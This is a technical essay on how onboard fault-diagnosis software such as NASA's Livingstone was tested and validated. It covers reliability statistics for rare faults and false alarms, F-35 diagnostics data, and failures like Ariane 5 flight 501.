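A test rig rarely reproduces everything about a working spacecraft, such as how its computer behaves under heavy load or what happens when a message goes missing. A trial in operation includes these conditions, but a mistake by the software can then harm a real mission. Happell, Miksell and Carlisle, in *Expert System Development Methodology and the Transition from Prototyping to Operations*, describe how this problem held back NASA's early expert systems. Operators would not accept a program without assurance that it worked, but developers could not test it adequately until it was running in the control room.

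### Expert systems in the control room

Engineers can test a diagnosis program by shadow running, in which the program diagnoses real data from the spacecraft but cannot send commands. They compare its diagnoses with those of the human controllers, and a wrong diagnosis does no harm as long as nobody acts on it.

Happell and colleagues worked on FIESTA, a program with more than 600 rules for NASA's Space Network, the relay satellites and ground stations that link spacecraft to their control centres. They first ran it on archived messages from Shuttle flights and satellites such as Landsat, and compared its diagnoses with those console operators had made at the time. They call this stage successful but give no count of agreements or errors. In 1989 they were still connecting FIESTA to live data. They planned formal tests only for its connections to the control centre's computers, not for the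 rules, because operators could disconnect the program if it caused trouble.

*SHARP* describes a program that was to analyse Voyager 2's radio link in parallel with live operations during the Neptune encounter of August 1989. *A report on SHARP (Spacecraft Health Automated Reasoning Prototype)* calls its use during the encounter a proof-of-capability demonstration. *Towards an operational fault isolation expert system* describes a prototype for diagnosing attitude and orbit control faults. Engineers installed it in the control centre of the Telecom 1 satellites in France, where the operators evaluated it.

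Other programs advised controllers during real missions. *Space Shuttle telemetry monitoring by expert systems in mission control* describes two that NASA first used to support flight-critical decisions on Shuttle mission STS-26 in 1988. One monitored communications and the other monitored the main engines. The communications program had about 500 rules written in CLIPS, the language also used for the astronaut backpack program. About 100 rules checked continuously for problems, and the rest ran only when these found a problem. Hughes's *CLEAR* describes a similar program that isolated faults in the Cosmic Background Explorer satellite's radio link and suggested corrections. The satellite's controllers later used it during live operations.

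The developers reported that the Shuttle workstations flagged problems on several flights before controllers noticed them on the older displays. However, the workstations also showed telemetry 3 to 4 seconds before the old mainframe did, so an earlier alarm did not necessarily mean better diagnosis.

Agreement with controllers is an imperfect test. If a program's rules come from the same people who check its answers, the program and the people may make the same mistakes. When they disagree, someone has to find out what really failed, which may be impossible with the spacecraft out of reach. Shadow running is better at measuring false alarms, because healthy data is plentiful, but it can't show what happens after a program acts on its own diagnosis.

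### How Livingstone diagnosed Deep Space 1

The Remote Agent did act on its own diagnoses. For parts of one week in May 1999 it commanded the Deep Space 1 probe, using Livingstone to work out what had failed. Bernard and colleagues illustrate the method with a switch that stays on:

1. The Remote Agent's executive orders the switch off. Livingstone receives a copy of the command and predicts that no current will flow.
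2. A sensor measures 0.3 amps. Monitoring software converts this to "not zero", because Livingstone works with categories instead of exact values.
3. The reading contradicts the prediction, so Livingstone searches its model and reports the likeliest explanation, that the switch is still on.
4. The executive asks for a remedy. Livingstone searches the same model for the cheapest action that would restore the required state, which here is to repeat the command.

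The current sensor could also be wrong. But if a separate position sensor also shows the switch as on, either one stuck switch or two faulty sensors could explain the readings. Livingstone would normally rank the stuck switch higher because it requires only one fault.

The Deep Space 1 model had 57 components, including 12 switches, their 12 position sensors and eight thruster valves. Most components had an "unknown" mode that was consistent with any reading, so Livingstone could report that a component had failed even if nobody had listed that kind of failure. This helps only if the component is in the model and the model allows it to fail. The model did not allow its three power buses to fail, because the engineers considered such a failure too unlikely, and too disastrous, to be worth diagnosing.

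### The ground tests

The team ran most of its tests on the computers that were fastest and easiest to get. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, call this a pyramid. Bernard and colleagues give the numbers:

| Test bed | Equipment | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Team's own simulator, up to 35 times real speed | 269 planner tests, repeated for six releases |
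| "Babybed" and "Radbed" | Team's own simulators, up to 7 times real speed | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| "Papabed" | Flight-type processor, the mission's simulators | 10, run once |
| "Hotbench" | Spare flight hardware and simulators | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Deep Space 1 test bed | Spare flight hardware and simulators | 2, on the final release |

One suite of 110 tests covered diagnosis and recovery for the most likely failures. Almost all the fault cases ran on the low-fidelity test beds. The team could fit only ten tests into four weeks on the Hotbench, so it used the two highest-fidelity test beds for normal operation and a few safety checks. Nayak and colleagues justified this by noting that the Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with the flight software on every test bed. This is a good reason to expect the same diagnosis from the same messages,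 but it does not show that the Remote Agent will receive those messages in flight.

Planner tests also exposed a weakness in choosing tests to cover every pair of values, the method that Schumann and colleagues later used for NASA's fuel-loading plant. Such tests could not reliably find one planning problem because it depended on three values: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of a turn. The engineers then studied the model by hand and identified 25 moments at which a new plan would take a different shape. They tested 88 of the 172,800 possible starting times, all at or around those moments, and found two more bugs.

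Towards the end, fixing a bug could be riskier than leaving it, because the team had no time to retest everything. The team's review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. The team often left the code alone and restricted the flight scenario so that the bug would not matter.

### Simulated faults and a lost message

To let mission managers take back control, a small program in the ordinary flight software carried every message to and from the Remote Agent and could disconnect it and shut it down. The team set the Remote Agent's fault thresholds slightly tighter than those of the spacecraft's normal fault protection so that the Remote Agent could respond first. If it took too long, the normal protection would terminate it and deal with the fault. The team tested these safeguards by making the Remote Agent use too much memory, processor time and radio bandwidth.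 Spacecraft engineers also reviewed the commands it issued in normal scenarios, and controllers rehearsed the experiment twice.

The team could not count on a real fault during the week, so it fed the Remote Agent false readings that imitated faults. The scenarios included these three:

| Simulated fault | Intended response |
|---|---|
| Camera power switch stuck on | Repeat the command, then declare the switch stuck and make a new plan with the camera on |
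| Electronics unit stops communicating | Reset the unit's connection to the data bus |
| Thruster valve stuck closed | Change to a control mode that works whichever of two valves is stuck |

In the thruster case, the diagnosis was useful but incomplete. The spacecraft's pointing error showed that one of two valves had stuck, but not which one. The same remedy worked for both, so Livingstone did not need to identify the stuck valve.

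The simulated camera fault ran as planned on the first day, and the planner produced a new plan. The mission's managers worried that switching the camera off would cause temperature changes, and the fault also kept the Remote Agent from ever doing so.

After the deadlock that ended the first run, the team flew a shorter scenario on the Friday with three simulated failures. A real problem also occurred when a message about the ion engine never reached the Remote Agent, making its estimate of the engine's state wrong. Soon afterwards, Nayak and colleagues blamed supporting software that had failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, and thought the Remote Agent was right to stop the start-up sequence. Bernard and colleagues later described a lost reading whose cause nobody had determined. The team had known that the Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending the readings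 at regular intervals could have prevented the error, but the team had considered this outside the experiment's scope. The error was harmless and the run continued.

Both papers report that the experiment met 100% of its validation objectives. The diagnosis objectives were to confirm that commands had worked, demonstrate detection of and recovery from a failure, and accept corrections from the ground. None limited the number of wrong diagnoses, so the Remote Agent could meet them all despite the error about the engine. The flight is good evidence that model-based diagnosis could run on a spacecraft and lead to sensible recoveries, but a handful of simulated faults can't establish how often the diagnoses would be right.

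### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One

The next version of Livingstone had a longer trial but less authority over the spacecraft. NASA had planned to fly it on the X-34 and X-37 vehicles but cancelled both programmes before either vehicle flew. In September 2004 engineers uploaded it to the Earth Observing One satellite, where it could report faults to the ground but not respond to them. Hayden, Sweet and colleagues explain in *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One* that Livingstone's model covered the two imaging instruments and the data recorder.

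The team wrote 17 scenarios: one normal imaging sequence, one with two images in succession, and 15 with a fault. To inject a fault, they changed only the readings needed to imitate it. A diagnosis counted as correct if it included the injected fault and any other explanations it listed were also possible, so it did not have to single out the faulty part.

Hayden, Sweet and Christa report in *Livingstone Model-Based Diagnosis of Earth Observing One* that Livingstone 2 passed all 17 scenarios when it ran alone on the ground, and 16 when it ran on a copy of the flight hardware. In ten of the 14 fault scenarios it passed on the copy, the program ended with more than one possible explanation, usually that either a component or its sensor had failed.

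Later evidence sometimes helped Livingstone 2 narrow down the possible faults. In one scenario, a sensor still showed that an instrument's cover was not fully open after a command to open it. Either the sensor had failed or the cover had stuck partway. When a later command closed the cover and a second sensor confirmed it, Livingstone 2 ruled out the stuck cover, leaving a faulty sensor as the only remaining explanation.

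The scenario that failed involved the data gate, which controls whether an instrument is acquiring an image. The simulated fault kept the gate closed when the software commanded it to open. But the software commanded it to close again before the reading from the first command had arrived. By then the gate was supposed to be closed, so the reading looked normal and Livingstone 2 missed the fault. The team expected the same result in orbit, and Hayden and colleagues again report success in 16 of the 17 scenarios there.

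Livingstone 2 then monitored normal operations for at least 143 days in total, in runs of up to 55 days. The satellite took about 15 sets of images a day, or more than 2,000 over the whole period. No real fault occurred in the parts that the model covered. Some components had failed earlier in the mission, and in the 2004 paper the team proposed modelling them so that the program could diagnose a real fault.

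The team also limited the program's exposure to new situations. When the satellite's planning software began handling seven more activities, the engineers wanted to extend the model but lacked the resources to develop and test the extension properly. They made only minimal changes, partly "to avoid blemishing the good record established thus far". This was sensible for an experiment in orbit, but it makes the record weaker evidence of how a larger model would perform.

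### Two false alarms

Livingstone 2 ran alongside the planning software on the data recorder's processor. It received the planning software's commands, but not those from the ground or from the satellite's main computer. It could therefore receive a reading that showed the effect of a command it had never received.

Livingstone 2 raised a false alarm during the December 2004 run because that version of the software did not pass it the radio commands. Sending images to the ground by radio changed the recorder's readings. The planning software normally kept Livingstone 2 from monitoring radio sessions, but this time the satellite began taking new images before a session had ended. Livingstone 2 was therefore running when the readings changed, and with no command to explain the change, it reported a fault. The engineers already knew about this gap, and the next version of the software passed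 the relevant commands to Livingstone 2.

The other false alarm came in September 2005, at the end of the 55-day run. The planning software switched on power to the mechanism that moves an instrument's cover. The power came on normally, but according to the log, Livingstone 2 received the power reading about 0.3 seconds before notice of the command, so it inferred that the power had come on by itself.

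The processor was 100% busy at the time. Software that handled readings had a higher priority than the task that sent Livingstone 2 notice of commands, so the notice was delayed even though the command itself went out on time. Before the flight, the team had written a tool to measure each task's processor use, but it did not work on the flight-type processor, and the schedule left no time to gather measurements even on the other ground computer. The processor had run short of time in orbit before, and the team had not found the root cause.

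Hayden and colleagues conclude that the 55-day run had no false alarms, but their table and log include this one. They also say that Livingstone 2 behaved correctly given the information it received. That is true of the search program and useful to know when fixing the system, but an operator would still have received a false alarm.

### Comparison with the limit monitors

The Earth Observing One satellite already had limit monitors, so Hayden and colleagues compared them with Livingstone. Two of the three authors worked at the NASA centre that developed Livingstone, and the third was the technical lead of the satellite's flight operations team.

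| | Limit monitors | Livingstone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Each affected reading can raise its own alarm | Can identify a common cause and clear the parts that depend on it |
| Sensor faults | Cannot distinguish them from component faults | Includes sensor failure among the possible explanations |
| Simplicity | Usually one reading and one limit, easy to inspect | A connected model, with extra software to handle timing |
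| Disabling | Operators can switch off one monitor at a time | Operators can stop the whole program or upload a changed model |
| Response | Can start a protective sequence | None in this trial |

The comparison rests mainly on the design of the two systems, because nobody tested both on the same set of faults and counted the errors. The trial tested root-cause analysis on a small scale, with the power supply to an instrument cover. It could not test a failure of the satellite's main power system, which was outside the model.

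Hayden and colleagues also argue that one consistent model avoids hidden links like the one between the satellite's two battery monitors. However, a single diagnosis program has no backup if it stops or loses its data. They acknowledge that nobody had shown the approach would work for a very large model. Livingstone 2 also did not indicate how serious a fault was or how soon it would cause harm, and it normally kept reporting a fault, even after a recovery, until someone shut the program down.

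### Matching commands with readings

On both flights, the known diagnostic errors came from missing or late information. A better search algorithm would not have helped much, because the model was comparing readings with the wrong commands.

A simpler form of this problem had already occurred in the Shuttle's expert systems. If a thruster is commanded to fire but its chamber pressure is low, a rule reports a failure to fire. A healthy thruster can therefore look faulty when the command reading is a second newer than the pressure reading. To prevent this, the developers stored the data in one-second blocks and made each application take all its readings from the same block. Earth Observing One could not rely on that method alone, because notice of a command and the resulting reading reached Livingstone 2 through different tasks.

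The engineers instead made the diagnosis system wait before checking the result of a command. After a command to open, a cover first entered an "opening" mode, in which the model accepted any sensor reading. When a timer ran out, the cover entered the "open" mode and its sensor readings had to match. The system could still diagnose faults in other components in the meantime. The sensors sent readings every 1 to 4 seconds, but the timers ran for 8 to 40 seconds because the overloaded software was so slow. Waits that long would be useless for a fault that becomes critical in five seconds. The timers also did not solve the problem with the power alarm, because they started only when notice of the command arrived.

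A realistic ground test therefore has to delay, reorder and drop messages, and load the processor as heavily as the mission will. Hayden and colleagues also recommend designing diagnosis into a spacecraft from the start. They had added Livingstone 2 to a satellite already in orbit. Some of the satellite's instrument controllers issued internal commands that never appeared on the data bus, so other software had to reconstruct them for Livingstone 2.

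### Onboard diagnosis after 2005

Hayden and colleagues reported the weaknesses they had found to the developers of HyDE, a successor that could also represent continuous behaviour such as changing power levels. HyDE took part in the 2009 diagnosis competition, but that used recorded data from a ground rig.

Automatic fault diagnosis was not yet standard on satellites in 2019, when ground operators still searched for the cause of a serious fault by hand, according to Chanthery and colleagues. The Carruthers observatory, launched in 2025, relies on safe responses that need no diagnosis. As of 2024, Gallon and colleagues had tested their neural network only in a simulator.

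## Service records and the statistics of rare faults

Livingstone 2 raised two false alarms in 143 days in orbit, and no real fault occurred that it could have diagnosed. Service records are often like this because monitors check their machines constantly and well-built machines seldom fail. Such records provide some evidence about how often a system raises false alarms, but very little about how well it detects real faults.

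### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a pump develops a fault once per million checks, and its monitor detects 99% of faults and gives one false alarm per 10,000 checks. Over 100 million checks, about 100 faults occur and the monitor detects about 99 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

The operator of this pump sees a false alarm about once a week and a real fault about once every two years, which is enough to make people distrust a monitor that works as designed. If *d* is the share of faults detected, *f* the chance of a false alarm per check and *p* the chance of a fault per check, then

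share of alarms that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Even if the monitor detected every fault, about 99% of its alarms would still be false. Reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection. If the monitor waited for two bad readings in a row before raising an alarm, and the noise in the readings were independent, false alarms would fall to one in 100 million checks and about 99% of alarms would be real.

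The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the machine has faults. On a worn pump with a fault every 1,000 checks, about 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. In the 2009 diagnosis competition, about half of the runs on the small power rig contained a fault, and at that rate nearly every alarm from this monitor would be real. The share of real alarms in a fault-injection campaign therefore doesn't predict the share in service, even if the detection and false alarm rates stay the same.

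### What a failure-free record shows

Service records also have to support claims about how rarely a system fails, whether by raising a false alarm, missing a fault or crashing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, assume that each input has the same small chance of causing a failure. The chance of running for *n* hours without a failure is then very close to e^(−λ*n*), where λ is the failure rate per hour.

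This chance falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. So if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n* per hour, a result known as the rule of three. At any higher rate, the system would run this long without failing less than 5% of the time. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, the true rate could be as high as one failure every 333 hours.

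The rule also applies to separate trials. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 99% of faults, an engineer has to inject about 300 faults, and the monitor has to detect all of them. The injected faults would also have to be a random sample of those that occur in service, but engineers usually choose them by judgement.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a far stricter requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. The official figure excluded software errors, but they saw no good reason to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk. They also thought the target reasonable, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and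 each aircraft has many such systems.

By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years for one unit running continuously, or a thousand years for a fleet of a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

### The case against testing alone

In a paper that also appeared in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average wait is more than 1.1 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units, and they note that projects can rarely afford more than ten.

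They then looked at two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each error as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd error would take about 340,000 years.

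Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The errors that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining errors take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. A correction can also introduce a new error, and only another long run without failures can rule that out.

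The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version is wrong once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong in the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, the chance of failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If the errors are not independent, that chance could be up to about one in 100.

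Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Engineers could measure how often versions fail together, but for a strict target this takes as long as testing the whole system.

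Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a system receives only one input a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only about 16 days. They did not think this would help much, because a flight control system typically receives ten or more inputs a second.

Fault monitors fall partly under the exception. A monitor can give a false alarm at every check, but it rarely has to respond to a real fault, so a simulator can present more faults in a day than the monitor would meet in its lifetime. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but pointed out that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that judges the answers. For a fault monitor, it may also be uncertain whether the simulated faults behave like real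 ones.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about software before they test it, such as how carefully the team worked and how its earlier products performed. Bayesian methods can include this knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results.

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini first considered an assessor with no useful prior knowledge. After *t* hours without a failure, this assessor should give the software an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, for example, the software has an even chance of running for another 1,000 but only a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours without a failure, it must already have done so for a billion.

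A strong prior could make up for limited testing, but it needs justification. If the target is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test can last only a thousand, the assessor essentially has to believe before the test that the software meets the target. A developer's track record rarely supports that much confidence. If all of a team's *n* earlier products met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes.

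Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed a different kind of prior. They argued that reviews and proofs give confidence that software has no serious errors at all, rather than that it fails at some particular low rate. If *c* is the probability that the software is free of such errors, and *q* is its chance of failing on each flight if it is not, then

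chance of *n* flights without a failure = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)^*n*.

The result cannot fall below *c*, however large *n* becomes. If the software contains an error, flight tests add confidence that it will not fail in the near future. Suppose *c* is 90% and the software has completed 1,000 flights without failing. With the least favourable value of *q*, the chance that the next 9,000 flights will also be failure-free is about 93%. For the next 100 million flights, the chance drops to about 90%.

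Rushby and colleagues therefore suggest that certifiers need enough confidence only for about the first six months, when few aircraft of the new type are flying. If nothing goes wrong, those flights support approval for the next six months with a larger fleet. They think this explains how certification works in commercial aviation. Under this approach, the first passengers help supply the evidence. The 2011 review by Littlewood and Strigini had described accepting a less stringent requirement early in a system's life as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

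The value of *c* is also hard to establish. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect to ever fail because of a certain kind of error, or counting systems that had never failed in use. They acknowledged that both approaches have weaknesses.

### Assuming the worst prior

Few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

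For example, an assessor may be 90% sure before testing that a monitor makes no more than one error per million checks, and want to be 95% sure that it makes no more than one per 100,000. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give a formula for cases like this. In the worst case, a good monitor makes exactly one error per million checks and a bad one makes just over one per 100,000. The assessor then needs *n* checks without an error, where

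0.9e^(−*n*/1,000,000) / (0.9e^(−*n*/1,000,000) + 0.1e^(−*n*/100,000)) = 0.95.

This gives about 83,000 checks, compared with 300,000 under the rule of three, which uses no prior. The two kinds of 95% confidence don't mean exactly the same thing, but the prior has cut the testing by almost three quarters, which helps when the target is modest. But for a target of one failure per billion hours, an assessor who began 90% sure of a rate of one per ten billion would still need about 830 million hours without a failure.

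These calculations assume that the checks are independent. The 2025 paper by Salako and Muhammad cites earlier results in which small departures from independence had a large effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how a cautious assessor's confidence can fall as failure-free runs accumulate, if the other evidence is weak and the runs may be correlated. A long series of successes may mean that the software is reliable or that every run was much like the one before. A satellite that repeats the same few activities every day could easily produce a long record of similar runs.

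Statistical testing is still useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it is hard to use it to demonstrate extremely low failure rates. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed limit.

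### The numbers for Livingstone 2

The targets for most fault monitors are much less strict than one failure per billion hours, so a few months of service can be informative. Two false alarms in 143 days is a rate of about five a year. The rule of three doesn't apply once a failure has occurred, but the same reasoning gives an upper limit. If the expected number of false alarms were about 6.3, there would be a 5% chance of seeing two or fewer. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 6.3 false alarms in 143 days, or about sixteen a year.

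The first false alarm could arguably be excluded because it came from a known gap that the engineers then closed. The later versions of the software ran for about 121 days with one false alarm. This is a rate of three a year, but because there is less data, the upper limit is still about fourteen a year. Hayden and colleagues concluded that the final 55-day run had no false alarms. Even if that were right, the upper limit from that run alone would be about twenty a year.

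These limits assume that false alarms arrive at random at a constant rate, but both of Livingstone 2's had specific causes. One came from an overlap between imaging and a radio session, and the other from an overloaded processor. A busier satellite might have had more, so counting false alarms per set of images may be more useful. Livingstone 2 had two in more than 2,000 sets, or about one per 1,000.

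The 143-day record gives no evidence about how well Livingstone 2 detects real faults, because none within its scope occurred. A program that never reported anything would have had a better record, since it would have given no false alarms. The only evidence that Livingstone 2 could detect faults in orbit is that it caught 14 of 15 simulated ones. If those had been a random sample of real faults, the 95% upper limit on the share it would miss would be about 28%. They were not, so that figure is only a rough guide.

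### The F-35's diagnostics

A large fleet produces much more data. The F-35 fighter has a diagnostic system that is supposed to detect faults in flight and trace each to a component that mechanics can replace. *F-35 JSF*, from the 2014 annual report of the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), compares the system's performance with the levels required once the fleet has flown 200,000 hours.

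| Measure | Required | May 2013 | May 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-critical failures that the system is able to detect | 98% | 74% | 81% |
| Detectable failures that it detected correctly | 98% | 73% | 81% |
| Electronic faults traced to one component | 90% | 77% | 72% |
| Other faults traced to one component | 70% | 70% | 79% |
| Other faults traced to three components or fewer | 90% | 80% | 85% |
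| Flight hours between false alarms | 50 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Flight hours between false alarms critical to flight safety | 450 | 69 | 170 |

In May 2014 the system gave more than four false alarms per flight hour, over 200 times the permitted rate. The rate had more than doubled in a year, although false alarms critical to flight safety had become rarer. DOT&E reports that fault detection and isolation had improved, and the table shows improvement in every measure of these except the tracing of electronic faults.

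Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all critical failures that the system caught. If it could detect 81% of critical failures and correctly detected 81% of those, it caught only about 66% of the total, assuming both figures describe the same set of failures. Meeting both requirements would give 96%.

The base-rate arithmetic also applies here. If an aircraft had, for illustration, one detectable failure every five flight hours, about 4% of alarms would be real with the 2014 figures and about 91% with the required figures. The mechanics could not rely on the system, so they ran extra built-in tests, added inspections and called on the manufacturer's staff. According to DOT&E, this work reduced the number of flights the aircraft could make.

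The 2014 figures describe an aircraft still in development, so they are a poor guide to how the system performs now. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, from the 2025 report, gives no rates for false alarms or fault isolation, although the US armed services had received 812 of the aircraft by then. It reports that pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, but that the maintenance database cannot log these resets automatically and pilots have tended not to report them. The reliability figures therefore understate how unstable the systems are. As in its three previous annual reports, DOT&E recommends that the aircraft's own diagnostic system record the resets.

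### Biases in the records

Unreported events bias other records too. An operator who silences a familiar false alarm may not write it down. If operators report only half of the false alarms, the true rate is twice the recorded one, and collecting a longer record will not correct the error. The confidence limits in the earlier calculations account for chance but not for missing reports.

Missed detections are even less likely to be recorded. Engineers learn of one only if they discover the fault in some other way, for example through the damage it causes or during an inspection. A fault that goes away by itself, or that a spare part hides, may never appear in the record, so the recorded detection rate will probably be too high.

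Maintenance staff may never learn whether an alarm was real. If a mechanic replaces a component and the old one passes its workshop tests, the alarm may have been false, or the component may have a fault that appears only in flight, when it is cold or vibrating. Counting every such case as a false alarm overstates the monitor's false alarm rate, and counting none understates it.

A monitor that acts on its diagnosis can destroy the evidence of whether the diagnosis was correct. The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad gives the example of a safety monitor in a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers can use the recorded data to simulate what would have happened without the braking, but the answer depends on the simulation. Spacecraft have the same problem when the software switches off a suspect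 unit and nobody wants to risk switching it back on.

The same paper shows that an incomplete record can make an assessor too confident, even one who tries to be cautious. Suppose the car's monitor works perfectly until an assessor is 95% sure of it, and then makes one error. If the record doesn't include the type of error, enough further correct decisions will restore the assessor's confidence. But if the record shows that the error was a false alarm, an assessor with the same prior beliefs may never regain that confidence.

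This happens because those beliefs leave open the possibility that a good enough monitor would never give a false alarm and would fail only by missing things. In the worst case, a single false alarm therefore proves that the monitor isn't good enough. The vaguer record restores the assessor's confidence only because it doesn't show that the error was a false alarm. Assessors can avoid the problem if they can justify a minimum rate for each kind of error, which requires separate evidence about each.

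Operators can also avoid running a monitor in conditions where it would fail. Livingstone 2 assumed that the satellite was idle when the program started, and would have given false alarms otherwise. According to Hayden and colleagues, the start-up procedure therefore let the program start only when the satellite was idle. This was a sensible precaution, but the false alarm rate therefore applies only to a program started that way.

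Finally, engineers often change the monitor while the record is accumulating. Suppose a monitor gives ten false alarms in its first year, the engineers widen its limit, and it gives none in the second. The average of five a year describes neither version. The upper limit on the new version's false alarm rate, based on the second year alone, is three a year. Any real faults the monitor caught in the first year are also weak evidence for the new version, because the wider limit might have missed them.

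A service record can still provide some evidence after operating conditions change, but its value is limited. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that completes 200 scenarios without failure after moving to new conditions. With no earlier record, the cautious assessor's confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 90%, and further old scenarios add very little.

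Changes in counting rules can have a similar effect. On the F-35, several attempts to repair one problem used to count as separate repairs. Officials later began to count them as a single long repair, which raised the average repair time although the work had not changed.

Teams that store the raw readings can avoid some of these problems by applying the new limit to the first year's data. They can then see which false alarms disappear and which real faults the monitor would still catch. A list of alarms is not enough for this, because it leaves out readings that came close to the old limit without crossing it.

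## Accidents and incidents in which the monitor was wrong

A monitor can be in service for years without anyone learning how it fails. After an accident, investigators can often use the recorded data and design documents to work out what the software calculated from one second to the next. A single well-documented accident can also refute a safety claim that years of trouble-free service seemed to support.

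In most of the cases below, the software worked as specified, but its designers had made a wrong assumption about how things fail.

| Assumption | Case | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate units don't go wrong together | Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996 | One software error stopped both inertial units |
| | Lufthansa flight 1829, 2014 | Two of three sensors froze at almost the same angle |
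| False readings are brief and isolated | Qantas flight 72, 2008 | A second false reading arrived just as the filter stopped ignoring the first |
| The software's own estimate is sound, and safe mode will work if it isn't | Hitomi satellite, 2016 | The estimate was wrong, and safe mode used wrong thruster settings |
| Too much thrust for the lever position means a runaway engine | All Nippon Airways Boeing 787, 2019, and airBaltic Airbus A220, 2021 | The protection shut down both engines when neither had run away |
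| Data inside the computer stay intact | Airbus A320 recall, 2025 | Solar radiation may have corrupted flight-control data |

### Duplicates that failed together

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It measured its attitude and motion with two inertial units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the main computer would switch to the standby if the active unit failed. According to *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996), each unit responded to a software exception (an operation the processor cannot complete) by reporting a failure, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor.

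The exception occurred when the software tried to convert a number that was too large for a 16-bit format, which can hold at most 32,767. The number depended on horizontal velocity, which built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4, where the same software had worked. The standby unit shut down 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

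Shutting down a unit is reasonable after a random hardware failure, because the other unit is probably healthy. It makes no sense after a software error when both units run the same program on the same flight. The Inquiry Board blamed the Ariane programme's culture of considering only random hardware failures.

The calculation that failed wasn't needed in flight. It aligned the unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it to avoid changing software that worked.

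Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected only four, partly to limit the processor's workload. They left the other three unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so a unit could meet every requirement and still fail in flight.

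Simulations of the whole flight were the last good chance to find the error. The project had planned to include the real inertial units, but in 1992 it replaced them with software models. One reason was that engineers could simulate a failed unit only with a model. This let them test failures they had anticipated, but it removed the equipment that contained the error they had not anticipated. The Board accepted that the reasons were technically valid but thought the decision clearly risky. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

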